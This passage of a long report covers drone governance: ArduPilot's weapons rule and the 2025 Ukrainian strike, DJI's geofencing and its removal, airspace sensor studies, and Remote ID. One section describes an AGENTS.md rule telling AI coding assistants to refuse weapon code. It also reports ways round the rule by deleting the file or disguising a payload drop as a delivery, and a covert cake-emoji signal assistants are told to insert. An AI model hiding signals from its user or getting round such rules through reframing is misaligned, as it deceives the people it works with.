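| Open-source analysts | Up to 23 | 15 |

The estimates are closer for destroyed aircraft than for damaged ones, probably because a burnt-out bomber is easier to see from space than a hole from a small explosive charge. Ukraine also had a reason to publicise a high number. It said it had attacked Tu-160s, one of Russia's two types of strategic bomber covered by an arms-control treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no images or video showing that any were destroyed. Even ten aircraft would be a serious loss, because the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that Ukraine hit have been out of production for decades.

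ArduPilot's founders sounded astonished. Chris Anderson wrote under footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Jason Short wrote that drones running ArduPilot had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, which is more than even Ukraine claimed. He said he would never have predicted it and added, "I just wanted to make flying robots." Short had handed over the multicopter code by 2012, and other people have long run the project, so these remarks aren't evidence of what its current maintainers thought.

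By then the code of conduct had been in force for more than seven years, but it gave no one a chance to stop the attack. The SBU could download the software, read the manual and make any changes on its own computers without a maintainer approving its code or answering its questions. No public evidence suggests that an ArduPilot developer helped, so the developers may well have kept their promise, which was only to stay out of weapons work themselves. The rule may also have discouraged less capable people, but nobody can count those who gave up after a refusal.

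### The argument over staying neutral

Many people in the drone community believe Ukraine is right to defend itself, which makes a rule against all weapons harder to accept. In the forum thread on military use, one member praised drones running ArduPilot for defending civilians and wrote that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. Another asked for the thread to be closed before it turned into a list of ways to use ArduPilot as a weapon.

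The case for neutrality is partly practical. ArduPilot's contributors live in many countries, including France, Brazil, Japan, Australia and the UK. If they helped only the armies they approved of, they would have to agree on which side was right in each war, and those who were outvoted might leave. Volunteers answering questions online can't check who is asking, so it is easier to refuse military help to everybody. Taking sides could also bring unwelcome attention. Brock told Hamill that ArduPilot might face a little pressure after such a high-profile use, and that cyberattacks were possible. Asked separately whether its developers should worry about becoming Russian targets, she said she hoped the publicity would instead attract more users and contributors.

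Opponents can reply that refusing everyone equally does more harm to a country improvising its defence, which might need advice from volunteers, than to one with a large arms industry, which hardly needs it. In the thread about electronic warfare, one user doubted that the Russians would struggle with the moral dilemma of using ArduPilot. Ukraine's success in June 2025 weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows how many drones Ukraine lost to problems that an ArduPilot developer could have solved quickly.

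More fundamentally, an open project can't help only one side. Brock pointed out that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had. Russia could also use any improvement or advice the project publishes. A company such as Auterion can choose its customers, but an ArduPilot developer who wants to help only one army would have to do it privately, and that would still break the code of conduct.

### Instructions for AI coding assistants

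By 2026, people were using AI assistants to write code for ArduPilot, and the maintainers had extended the weapons rule to cover this. In AGENTS.md, a file in the main folder of the project's code repository, they tell assistants to "never generate code that supports weaponization". The code of conduct applies in full to work done with AI, and the human who submits the code is responsible for it. Most of the file covers everyday matters such as testing and formatting.

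The instruction takes effect like this:

1. A developer downloads the project, including AGENTS.md, and opens the folder with a coding assistant.
2. The assistant's software finds the file and adds its text to the prompt, which is everything the AI model reads before it responds.
3. The model reads the rule together with the developer's request. If it follows the rule, it refuses to write code for a weapon.

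The autopilot itself doesn't check whether any of this happened. Many people use AI through a chat website that never opens the project folder. A group called fossuav publishes a separate set of AI instructions for ArduPilot, and its guide says that Google's Gemini command-line tool reads the files automatically, while people using chat websites have to provide the material themselves. The guide also includes a command for removing the files. Anyone can delete AGENTS.md just as easily, or only its sentence about weapons, and the licence allows it. They can also choose an AI model that doesn't follow the rule.

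Someone who doesn't change the file can still get around it by describing the job differently. A request for code that releases a parcel over a chosen point sounds like it comes from a delivery service, and the assistant can't see what is in the parcel. Human developers had the same trouble judging requests that involved bags of flour.

The maintainers evidently expect some users to be dishonest. If a user asks an assistant to hide that AI helped write the code, the maintainers' instruction in the file is to put a cake emoji in the description as a secret sign to reviewers. This trap works only if the assistant obeys the maintainers over the user and the user hasn't read the file, which is public.

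PX4's rules for AI-assisted work, *AI Coding Assistants*, do not mention weapons. The document requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for every line. It acknowledges that reviewers cannot reliably detect undisclosed AI use and will not try to.

ArduPilot's instruction is most likely to work on contributors who want their code in the official version. They have little reason to delete the file, and if an assistant writes something that looks like part of a weapon, a maintainer can still reject it, whereas maintainers never see code written for a private fork.

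## How geofencing works and who can switch it off

ArduPilot's weapons rule works only on people who choose to follow it. A geofence is a rule built into the aircraft's software, so the drone can stop at a boundary even if the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward. Its value as a safety measure depends on who draws the boundary and who can remove it. Open-source projects left both decisions to the owner, while DJI made them itself.

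### From a GPS position to a stop

A geofence repeats four steps throughout a flight:

1. The drone estimates its position, mainly from GPS.
2. It compares this position with a stored map of boundaries. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, describes DJI's drones doing this with a map of no-fly zones, the areas that the manufacturer's geofence stops them from entering.
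3. It calculates how far away the nearest boundary is. For a circular zone, this is the distance to the centre minus the radius. For a zone with straight sides, the software can measure the distance to each side and take the smallest.
4. If the boundary is too close, the drone warns the pilot or takes over.

"Too close" depends on how quickly the drone can stop. Suppose a drone is flying straight towards a boundary at 15 metres per second, and its brakes can take 3 metres per second off its speed every second. Its braking distance is:

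speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

If half a second passes between the GPS reading and the start of braking, the drone covers another 7.5 metres. The GPS position may also be wrong by 5 metres, so the boundary could be that much closer than the software calculates. The drone therefore has to act 37.5 + 7.5 + 5 = 50 metres before the line. At half the speed it would need only about 18 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

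A geofence that reacts only when an aircraft reaches the boundary will let a fast one through. DIY Drones published a simulation of an early ArduPilot fence with a 100-metre ceiling. The simulated quadcopter climbed at high throttle, and its momentum carried it past the ceiling before the fence pulled it back. It then bounced between the fence's walls at 25 metres per second for five hours without escaping. A wider safety margin would prevent the overshoot, but it would also keep pilots out of some permitted airspace.

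### Fences that owners draw themselves

Andrew Tridgell wrote ArduPilot's fence for model planes, which has been available since December 2011. He and other hobbyists mainly wanted to stop losing aircraft. The developer who adapted the fence for multicopters said that in all four of his crashes, he made a mistake, the wind or the aircraft's own speed carried it away, and he had to cut the motors while he could still see it. One reader replied that he would not fly again until the feature came out.

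The owner still controls every part of the fence. According to ArduPilot's current documentation, *GeoFencing*, the owner turns the fence on, draws the boundary in ground-control software, sets the safety margin and chooses what the aircraft does if it crosses the boundary. For a plane, the options range from alerting the pilot to flying home automatically. The documentation describes training as one of the main uses, since a beginner can try difficult manoeuvres and trust the autopilot to turn the aircraft round before it leaves the area.

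ArduPilot's *Cylindrical Fence* describes the simplest geofence, a circle around the take-off point with a ceiling. It needs a good GPS signal. A pilot who deliberately overrides it meets a backup fence 20 metres further out, and can override that too. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* says owners can also draw areas for the drone to stay inside or keep out of, with up to 70 corners. The project's official tools include commands to disable the fence or delete its coordinates.

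An owner could use these tools to fence off an airport, but the software doesn't do it automatically. On ArduPilot's forum, a user named Dave asked whether his aircraft would start at a model flying field where he was taking some students, less than five miles from an airport. It would, because the airport circles on his laptop were only information, and the flight controller had no no-fly zones unless the owner added some. PX4's *Geofence* describes a similar arrangement.

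This design protects the drone well, since the person who would lose the aircraft has a good reason to leave the fence on. It protects airline passengers much less, because a beginner who doesn't know there is a runway behind the trees won't draw a fence around it.

### How DJI's GEO system worked

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones for its customers' drones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones. An early version limited a drone's height within five miles of an airport and prevented it from flying at all within 1.5 miles, according to a Washington Post reporter quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2015), a blog that opposes technology regulation.

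In January 2015, a drunk employee of a US intelligence agency crashed a friend's DJI drone on the White House lawn. In response, DJI announced an update that would stop its drones from flying within 25 kilometres of central Washington. That August, pilots flew drones close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed making geofences compulsory in every drone sold in the United States, but his bill stalled.

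In November 2015, DJI announced Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), a replacement for its no-fly zones. DJI (2015) said experience had shown that strict geofencing was usually the wrong approach, because it had found someone with permission to fly in almost every place it might have wanted to fence off. GEO therefore allowed pilots to unlock some zones. It also added prisons and power plants to the map, along with temporary restrictions around forest fires and large sporting events.

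GEO began with warning, authorization and restricted zones. DJI's later airport maps also had enhanced warning zones and altitude zones.

| Zone | Typical place | What the drone did | How a pilot could still fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Protected wildlife area | Showed a message | Carry on |
| Enhanced warning | Outer ring around an airport | Waited for the pilot to respond | Tap "Confirm" |
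| Altitude | Land beyond the ends of a runway | Refused to climb above 60 or 150 metres | Stay below the limit |
| Authorization | Land close to an airport | Refused to take off | Verify an account and unlock the zone in the app |
| Restricted | Runway, central Washington | Refused to take off, or hovered at the boundary | Apply to DJI, where it allowed exceptions |

DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes the restricted zone as a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide that extended 3 kilometres beyond each end of the runway. For a 3-kilometre runway, this meant the drone would not take off within an area of nearly 11 square kilometres.

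To unlock an authorization zone, a pilot had to verify a DJI account with a payment card or mobile phone number. DJI said that it would not keep these details, but that its verification partner might provide them to investigators after an incident. The pilot did not have to prove that anyone had given permission for the flight. The check could still reduce careless use, because the pilot had to stop, read a warning and leave a traceable record, but it would have been less of a deterrent to a smuggler with a prepaid phone.

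To draw the zones, DJI had to interpret the law. Congress had mentioned heliports and seaplane bases in a section about government drones, but only "an airport" in the section about hobbyists, so DJI concluded that heliports needed at most a warning. Around Washington, DJI restricted everything within 15 miles but let pilots unlock the ring between 15 and 30 miles out, which covered about 2,120 square miles and included long-established model flying clubs. These choices were sensible, but a regulator would normally make such choices, after consulting the people affected.

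DJI opposed making geofencing compulsory. It insisted that GEO was "advisory only" and that pilots had to check the law themselves. But GEO could stop an aircraft from taking off, and many owners noticed the contradiction.

### Pilots who needed permission twice

DJI initially announced that pilots would not be able to unlock restricted zones. *DJI releases public beta of GEO* (Schroth, 2016) reports that by January 2016, when DJI released a public test version of GEO, it was inviting anyone with authorisation to contact it. A commercial pilot could therefore need permission from both the government and the manufacturer.

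A pilot writing for DroneXL (2025) described this process at Philadelphia's sports stadiums, which are close to the city's airport. The pilot got a waiver from the FAA, then had to send it to DJI and wait for the company to unlock the drone. The pilot felt only the FAA should have had a say.

Accounts differ on how long pilots waited for DJI to unlock a zone. In *DJI, Hackers, Conspiracy Theories and the Geofencing Controversy* (Murison, 2017), Brendan Schulman, DJI's head of policy, said that pilots could unlock authorization zones instantly and that DJI handled requests for restricted zones in a few days, or faster if they were urgent. Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant and critic of DJI, said the company took weeks or never replied. DJI (2018) later announced that it had staff working around the clock and was answering most professional requests within 30 minutes.

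That seems to have reduced the problem without solving it. In January 2025, DJI acknowledged that pilots with instant approval from the FAA's automated system still had to wait for someone at DJI to review their application, which it said was especially hard on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI was by then defending its decision to remove the zones, so it had a reason to emphasise their faults, but pilots had been making the same complaint for years.

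Emergency services could avoid some of the delay by applying in advance. Schulman said DJI could unlock a fire department's whole area before any emergency. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a page on a Colorado government site, provides a letter that agencies can copy onto their own letterhead to ask DJI to remove geofencing from all their drones throughout the state.

An agency that hadn't arranged this could have its drones grounded during an emergency. In *Search & Rescue operation waivers*, a thread on a forum for DJI owners, a volunteer describes a search in New Mexico. The team asked the FAA for permission to fly beyond the pilots' sight, and the FAA agreed within an hour. It also closed the surrounding airspace to protect the search. Within a couple of hours, the closure had reached DJI's database and grounded several of the team's drones. The volunteer was relieved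 to find that pilots could unlock the zone themselves.

The database had worked as DJI intended, since keeping other people's drones away from a search is useful. But the closure exempted the search team, and the drone had only a location and a time to check against. A geofence can handle such exceptions only if someone enters them before the flight.

### Why owners removed the limits

DJI's maps also blocked some flights that needed no special permission. New York's parks department had set aside a field in Queens for model aircraft and drones, but the field was within five miles of an airport, according to Quartz's *DJI is letting people override its software that prevents its drones flying*. DJI later admitted that its airport zones followed an international standard and did not always match the FAA's data.

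Other owners objected on principle. After the White House crash, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, accepted that there were reasons to restrict flying over Washington. It was more concerned that a manufacturer could change a product after sale without the owner's agreement. The group argued that US copyright law made this worse, because its ban on breaking digital locks left owners unsure whether they could legally replace the software.

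The dispute grew in May 2017, when DJI announced that owners would have to activate their drones through an online account after the next update. An unactivated drone would lose its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. On DJI's forum, DJI Joe (2017) quoted an owner who was not completely against regional limits but called adding them after the sale a breach of contract. Murison quoted another customer, who said that the use of a product was a matter for the user and the government, not the manufacturer.

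By June 2017, a Russian company was selling modifications that removed DJI's no-fly zones and height limits. IBTimes UK reported prices from $200 to $550. Other people worked on ways to remove the limits for free and shared their results in social media groups. Finisterre, who was helping owners get past the restrictions, said he had official permission to fly near his home but his drone still would not fly there. He denied encouraging dangerous flights and said he wanted to push DJI to do better.

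*DJI's Safety Efforts Being Thwarted by Commercial Hacking Company* (Braasch, 2017) reports that the Russian company similarly said it started because DJI's limits stopped its own aerial filming business from working, even with permission from local authorities. A spokesperson told DroneLife (2017) that approval from DJI took too long and that many countries' laws were looser than DJI's limits. The company had a commercial interest in giving these reasons, and its advertising also appealed to other customers, with an image of a drone apparently 5,600 feet above Moscow.

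DJI withdrew vulnerable versions of its firmware and updated drones that customers already owned. It said publicly that the update had fixed the reported problems and that it would release more updates without announcing them. It refused to cover damage caused by modifications under warranty, and condemned anyone who modified a drone for illegal or unsafe use.

People who modified drones told Murison (2017), in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, that the update had come out weeks earlier and that they had carried on anyway. They probably enjoyed boasting, but DJI promised further updates, which suggests that it didn't expect this one to stop them either.

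Schulman blamed the headlines on "a very small minority of customers". DJI published no figure to support this, but it is plausible, since most people who buy a drone to film their holidays never need to fly near a runway. It is also compatible with a report in The Droning Company, which cites a security contractor who told Politico that any DJI drone seen in Washington had been modified. If the geofence was working, unmodified DJI drones could not take off there, so modified ones would make up most of those guards saw, however few existed nationwide.

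### The comparison with copy protection

Two years earlier, in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier had compared DJI's no-fly zones to digital rights management, the software companies use to stop customers copying films, music and games. He predicted that the zones would fail in the same ways.

His post is only a few sentences long and leaves the reasoning to the writer Cory Doctorow. The usual argument against copy protection goes like this:

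1. The manufacturer has to give the lock to the person it wants to restrict, who can examine it at home for as long as they like.
2. Only one skilled person has to find a way past it.
3. That person can publish the method or sell it, and other people can use it without having the same skill.

The Technology Liberation Front had made a similar prediction in January 2015. It expected that buyers would start looking for a way round the limits within minutes and that rival companies would advertise unrestricted drones. It feared that the government would then require every manufacturer to add the limits.

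The first prediction came true in 2017, but the second was less accurate, at least at first. Leswing reported in November 2015 that 3D Robotics had just introduced its own geofencing feature and that smaller companies supported the idea. Congress did not make geofences compulsory either. In any case, buyers who wanted no limits could build a drone with ArduPilot.

Readers of Schneier's blog replied that he had misunderstood what the zones were for. One argued that the zones protected users from breaking laws they had never heard of, and were not meant to stop malicious users. Another said the zones kept honest people honest. DJI likewise said it had designed GEO mainly for newcomers who flew for fun. A member of its European policy team told IBTimes UK that the limits were there to help "the average responsible person".

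This is a good reply, because copy protection and geofences fail differently. Once one unprotected copy of a film is online, everyone can download it, so the locks on other copies do little to prevent piracy. Removing the limits from one drone leaves them in place on every other drone. Each owner has to decide to remove them, spend time or money doing it, and risk the warranty. Many people would like a free film, but hardly any beginners intend to fly across a runway. A geofence can therefore prevent many accidents even if it doesn't stop a determined smuggler.

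Honest people also had reasons to remove the limits, which weakened this defence. Another reader of the blog predicted that manufacturers would willingly copy a free warning system that pilots could bypass, but that owners would break a lock that wrongly stopped them from flying in their own gardens. Something close to this happened. Pilots with permission to fly gave sellers of modifications a respectable market, and people without permission could buy the same products. When DJI blocked lawful flights by mistake, it added to the demand for modifications, so more accurate maps and faster approvals would probably have protected the system better than another firmware update.

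One commenter suggested a different benefit. If ordinary drones could not fly near the White House, guards could assume that anyone who flew one there meant harm. This could help them react faster, even though some people can remove the limits. But assuming this about every drone would be dangerous, because a home-built aircraft might never have had a geofence and its pilot might be lost.

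## What the data show after DJI ended its no-fly zones

DJI eventually ended its no-fly zones itself, starting in January 2024 with the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed that June. In January 2025, DJI extended the change to the rest of the EU and, from January 13, to the United States.

### From blocked take-offs to warnings

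In the United States, DJI's flight apps now show the FAA's map instead of the company's own, and the old restricted zones have become "enhanced warning zones". A pilot beside a runway gets an alert but can dismiss it and take off. The law still requires FAA permission there, but the drone no longer stops a pilot who doesn't have it. DJI said in its announcement that owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so the change did not reach every drone on the same day.

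DJI argued mainly that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight. It also said that national authorities now published their own maps, and that in more than a decade regulators had not made geofencing compulsory, preferring measures such as Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training. These are good arguments about who should decide where a drone may fly, but they don't show that a warning prevents as many dangerous flights as a block. On that point DJI said only that the European change had brought "no evidence of increased risk", and it gave no figures.

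Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, had defended the zones while at the company and publicly objected to the change. He called it a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He was worried about careless use rather than deliberate misuse, and expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about restricted airspace.

Some people suspected a political motive. The announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI drones, as Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). DJI denied any connection and said it had postponed the US update by some months to make sure it worked. Its account is believable because the European rollout began a year earlier.

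The announcement also came days after a DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles, damaging it and grounding it for a time. DJI's zones were still active in the United States, so their removal cannot have caused the collision. The collision is also weak evidence that the zones had failed. The authorities had closed the airspace around two large fires, but Moore writes that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the closed areas. Interfering with a firefighting aircraft is illegal everywhere, but a geofence can only enforce restrictions drawn on a map. If Moore is right about the path, even a geofence that matched the closures exactly would not have prevented the collision.

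### Flights near airports while the zones were active

The best evidence on blocks and warnings comes from Daytona Beach, Florida, in 2018. For *Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B*, Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues used a receiver that detects DJI drones. They put it on a building next to the city's airport and recorded 192 flights by 73 drones in 13 days, according to AIN's *Study* (2018), a news report on the paper.

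The team compared the flights with the FAA's facility maps, which divide the controlled airspace around an airport into squares and show the height, from zero to 400 feet, up to which the FAA can readily authorise drones in each. AOPA reported that 38 of the 177 flights inside the squares (21 percent) were above the limit. The researchers used each drone's height when the receiver first detected it, so they would have missed any that climbed past the limit later.

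They also detected far fewer flights where DJI's restrictions were tighter, and concluded that zones do little to deter pilots unless they actually restrict flight. This finding supports Schulman, but it didn't come from an experiment. The tightest restrictions were next to runways, where fewer people would want to fly a drone anyway, so the software probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The restrictions also didn't stop every flight. Several drones appeared within a nautical mile of the airport. DJI's software may have kept two of them on the ground, but the researchers could not work out how the others had been able to fly.

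Other records show that drones often came close to aircraft while the zones were active. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) describes a study that found 24 occasions around Dallas-Fort Worth airport between August 2018 and July 2021 when a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. Most were within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone. The researchers wanted drones kept 3.5 miles from the ends of the riskiest runways instead of about 1 mile. An Associated Press analysis found that drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of the near misses that airline crews reported in 2024 around take-off and landing at the 30 busiest US airports.

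A larger study, known as A50, covers the last year before the US change. For *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025) collected Remote ID broadcasts from November 2023 to November 2024, using six receivers in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach. Of 6,037 flights with height data, 22.4 percent went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling, at some point. Most came back down fairly quickly, since only about 14 percent of the broadcasts came from above that height.

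Many pilots appear to stop at a height limit when they reach one. In 1,441 flights the drone peaked between 350 and 400 feet, more than twice as many as in any other 50-foot band. None of the flights that broke the legal limit went above about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in one of DJI's apps.

A50 also recorded flights that a perfect geofence would have stopped unless the pilot had permission. During an official visit to Indianapolis in July 2024, two DJI drones flew inside the closed airspace. The researchers thought one probably belonged to the police but were less sure about the other. In Terre Haute, a drone took off near a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. The researchers couldn't check whether any of these pilots had permission.

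### Why the two sensor studies are hard to compare

The follow-up study, A83, has data up to November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected in the study, and that 58 percent of operations in mapped airport areas were above the local height limit. DroneXL commented that DJI's geofencing "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions".

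Anyone who sets 58 percent beside A50's 22.4 percent might conclude that illegal flying had more than doubled. But the lower figure counts flights above 400 feet anywhere, whereas the higher one counts operations near airports, where the limit may be 50 feet or zero. A50 also has figures for local limits at three airports, which are a closer match:

| Airport | Flights in the mapped area | Flights above the local limit | Radio messages from above the limit |
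|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 218 (53%) | 72% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 161 (48%) | 89% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 99 (26%) | 38% |
| All three | 1,120 | 478 (43%) | 62% |

The last two columns differ because a flight counts once, however long it lasts, while a drone sends at least one message every second. A drone that hovers above the limit for twenty minutes adds far more messages than one that crosses it briefly. Some models transmit up to 16 times a second, so they add more messages for the same flight time.

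A83's 58 percent could refer to either flights or messages, because the passages that Unmanned Airspace quotes mention both "operations" and "telemetry". The share rose by 15 percentage points if the figure refers to flights, but fell by about 4 if it refers to messages. The share of flying above 500 feet appears to have fallen, from 12.9 percent of flights or 9.9 percent of messages in A50 to 5.3 percent of operations in A83.

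None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DJI's decision. A83 used 166 receivers at 64 locations. DroneXL says A50 used the same network, but A50's own report lists only seven receivers. In A50, the share of flights above the limit was twice as high in Columbus as in Terre Haute, under the same zones policy and federal rules, so adding dozens of new places could easily change the average by more than DJI's decision did. A83's work began in November 2024, so its data may include some flights from before the US change. *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a summary from ASSURE, the university alliance that runs both studies for the FAA, calls the findings preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

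The local limits are also a poor measure of what DJI's software used to stop. DJI's strictest zones covered runways and the land close to them, while the FAA's maps extend much further out. The Daytona Beach team suggested in 2018 that DJI build the FAA's height limits into its system. DroneXL's comment overstates what the zones prevented, since 43 percent of A50's flights near the three airports broke the local limit while the zones were still active.

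Some of those flights may have been legal, because pilots can get special permission to go higher. The A50 researchers could not match about two-thirds of the flights in the mapped areas to an approval from the FAA's automated system, but they had no access to records of other kinds of permission. Their prediction that removing the zones would lead to more incursions is sensible, but their data end before the change.

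### What the FAA's sighting reports show

The FAA also collects reports of drones from pilots, police and the public. It receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The figures below combine counts from the news site The Debrief with those in Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026).

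| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | – | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | – | 532 | – |
| October to December | – | 304 | – |

Reports rise in warm weather, when more people fly, so the near-doubling between the first two quarters of 2026 is mostly seasonal. Comparing the same quarter across years makes more sense.

April–June reports fell by 2.6 percent, from 617 in 2025 to 601 in 2026. But DJI had removed the zones before both quarters, so this fall cannot show the effect of removing them. The difference of 16 reports is also small enough to be due to chance. If reports arrived independently of one another, the difference between two such counts would typically vary by about √(617 + 601) ≈ 35 through chance alone.

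Reports for January to March rose by 26 percent in 2025, which Walker (2025), an industry witness at a House hearing, cited as part of a "sharp escalation" in drone threats. In the same months of 2026 there were 320 reports, slightly fewer than when the zones were active. If the removal had caused the rise, reports should have stayed high or kept growing as more owners installed the update.

A temporary increase in attention is a more likely explanation. In late 2024, people in New Jersey reported large numbers of mysterious drones. US agencies said most of the sightings appeared to be aircraft, stars or hobbyist drones (Shepardson, 2024, *Drone talk has people pointing lasers at aircraft over New Jersey*, Reuters). Pilots and the public were probably still watching the sky more closely in early 2025.

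A single earlier quarter is a weak baseline. Counting the reports in the FAA's published spreadsheets for the other quarters of 2023 and 2024 would show whether 327 was typical. Magill gives one older figure, 382 for October to December 2019, compared with 304 for the same months of 2025. Too much else changed in those six years to infer much about geofencing from the difference.

National totals can also hide local changes. ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) describes a rise around the city's airports. Crop-spraying pilots fly very low, and the share of operators reporting unsafe encounters with drones rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 16 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. The share rose no faster after DJI's change than before it.

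### Drones nobody sees and sightings nobody confirms

Many reported drone sightings are never confirmed. In June 2026, a United Airlines crew approaching Newark reported a possible drone. The FAA reviewed the report with the FBI and local police and found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching John F. Kennedy airport, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

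The altitude makes some of these reports doubtful. Only 138 of the 6,037 flights in A50 went above 1,200 feet. A drone reported at 3,000 feet could be home-built or modified, or the pilot who reported it could have mistaken a balloon or a bird for a drone. In any of these cases, DJI's no-fly zones would have made no difference. Including such reports in the total makes it harder to notice a change among ordinary DJI owners, the people the zones affected.

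Pilots also miss most drones. At Daytona Beach, A50's receiver recorded 161 flights above the local limit between about February and August 2024. The FAA received five sighting reports from the area in the first nine months of that year. A small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit, particularly when it hovers. Bad flights could therefore increase considerably without leading to many more sightings.

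Other things also changed in 2025. Automated approvals to fly in controlled airspace were 9.2 percent higher from January to November than in the same months of 2024, which suggests that more people were flying there. The FAA (2026) also reported fining several drone operators that year and suspending or revoking the licences of others, which may have made some pilots more careful. The sighting counts make a large, lasting national surge after the removal unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller increase among beginners.

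### How someone could test the effect

A good test would count flights inside the areas that DJI used to block, as a share of all drone flights nearby. It would also need:

- the same receivers in the same places before and after the change, compared at the same time of year;
- records of which pilots had permission, because DJI removed the zones partly to make lawful flights easier, and extra lawful flights are not a safety failure;
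- information on which drones had installed the update;
- a comparison group that kept the zones over the same period.

Finding a comparison group is the hardest part in the United States, because the change applied nationwide and to almost every drone the receivers detect. The few drones from other brands have different kinds of owners and uses. Researchers could still repeat A50's calculations with receivers at its original sites, which would at least avoid comparing Indiana with the rest of the country.

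Europe offers a better opportunity because DJI removed the zones there in stages. In spring 2024, pilots in Germany had only warnings, while pilots in Estonia still had the old zones. A researcher could compare how much each country changed from the previous spring:

effect = (after − before in Germany) − (after − before in Estonia)

Suppose unauthorised flights near runways rose from 10 to 14 per 1,000 in Germany and from 10 to 12 in Estonia. Growth in the hobby or better detection might explain the increase of 2 that both countries share. Germany's additional increase of 2 would be the estimated effect of removing the zones.

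This assumes the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which may not be true. DJI started with countries whose official maps met technical standards, and those countries may also have had better-informed pilots or stricter policing. Comparing several countries at each stage would help, as would checking that their trends were similar before 2024. The last EU countries lost the zones in January 2025, so a study would now have to rely on sensor or incident records kept at the time. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

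## Remote identification of drones and their pilots

When DJI ended its no-fly zones, it noted that regulators preferred other measures, including Remote ID. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identity and position by radio, along with the position of the pilot or the take-off point, but it can still fly wherever its pilot sends it. The FAA compares Remote ID to a number plate, which helps the police find the owner of a speeding car but doesn't stop the car from speeding.

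Congress told the FAA in 2016 to develop standards for identifying drones and their operators from a distance. The resulting rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), is meant partly to help officials tell law-abiding pilots from people who may be a threat. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and pilots by September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing the rule on pilots until March 2024 because add-on transmitters were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for flying sites.

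To get from a drone in the sky to a penalty, five things have to happen:

1. The owner registers with the FAA and lists the serial number of the drone or its transmitter.
2. The drone broadcasts throughout the flight.
3. Someone has a receiver within range.
4. An official looks up the serial number and finds the owner's name.
5. The FAA or the police take action.

If the broadcast shows where the pilot is standing, an officer with a suitable phone app can skip the lookup and walk over to the pilot. The officer has to be quick, since most flights last less than 35 minutes.

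### Three ways to comply

The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gives pilots three options.

| | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module | Recognised flying site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the broadcast | Serial number of the drone, or a session ID that gives the pilot more privacy | Serial number of the module | None |
| Positions in the broadcast | Drone and pilot | Drone and take-off point | None |
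| Where the pilot may fly | Anywhere flying is legal | Anywhere flying is legal, with the drone in sight | Inside the site, with the drone in sight |
| If the equipment fails before take-off | The drone must refuse to take off | The pilot must not take off | Not applicable |

A drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast at least once a second, and the positions it broadcasts must be within 100 feet of the true ones 95 percent of the time. If a built-in system or a module stops broadcasting in flight, the FAA's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement* requires the pilot to land as soon as practicable.

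The FAA approves flying sites for drones that have no Remote ID, though a drone that has it must still broadcast there. Only schools, colleges and the national flying organisations that the FAA recognises can apply for a site, and each approval lasts four years.

Hobby drones of 250 grams or less need neither registration nor Remote ID, which is a large exception. The DJI Mini 4 Pro was the model that sensors detected most often in A83, the follow-up to the A50 traffic study, with 19 percent of the total, according to DroneXL (2026). It weighs just under the limit with its standard battery, so a hobbyist can legally fly one without broadcasting anything.

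### How many owners have complied

The FAA gave the A50 researchers adoption figures for mid-April 2025, which they published in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*:

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share | Built-in / module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50.03% | 81% / 19% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 30.51% | 76% / 24% |
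| Both | 871,264 | 346,831 | 39.8% | 79% / 21% |

A year after enforcement began, about three in five registrations still had no Remote ID on file. This figure is only a rough guide, because a commercial registration covers one drone, while a recreational one covers an owner, who may have several. A hobbyist with one drone that broadcasts Remote ID and four that don't presumably counts as having it.

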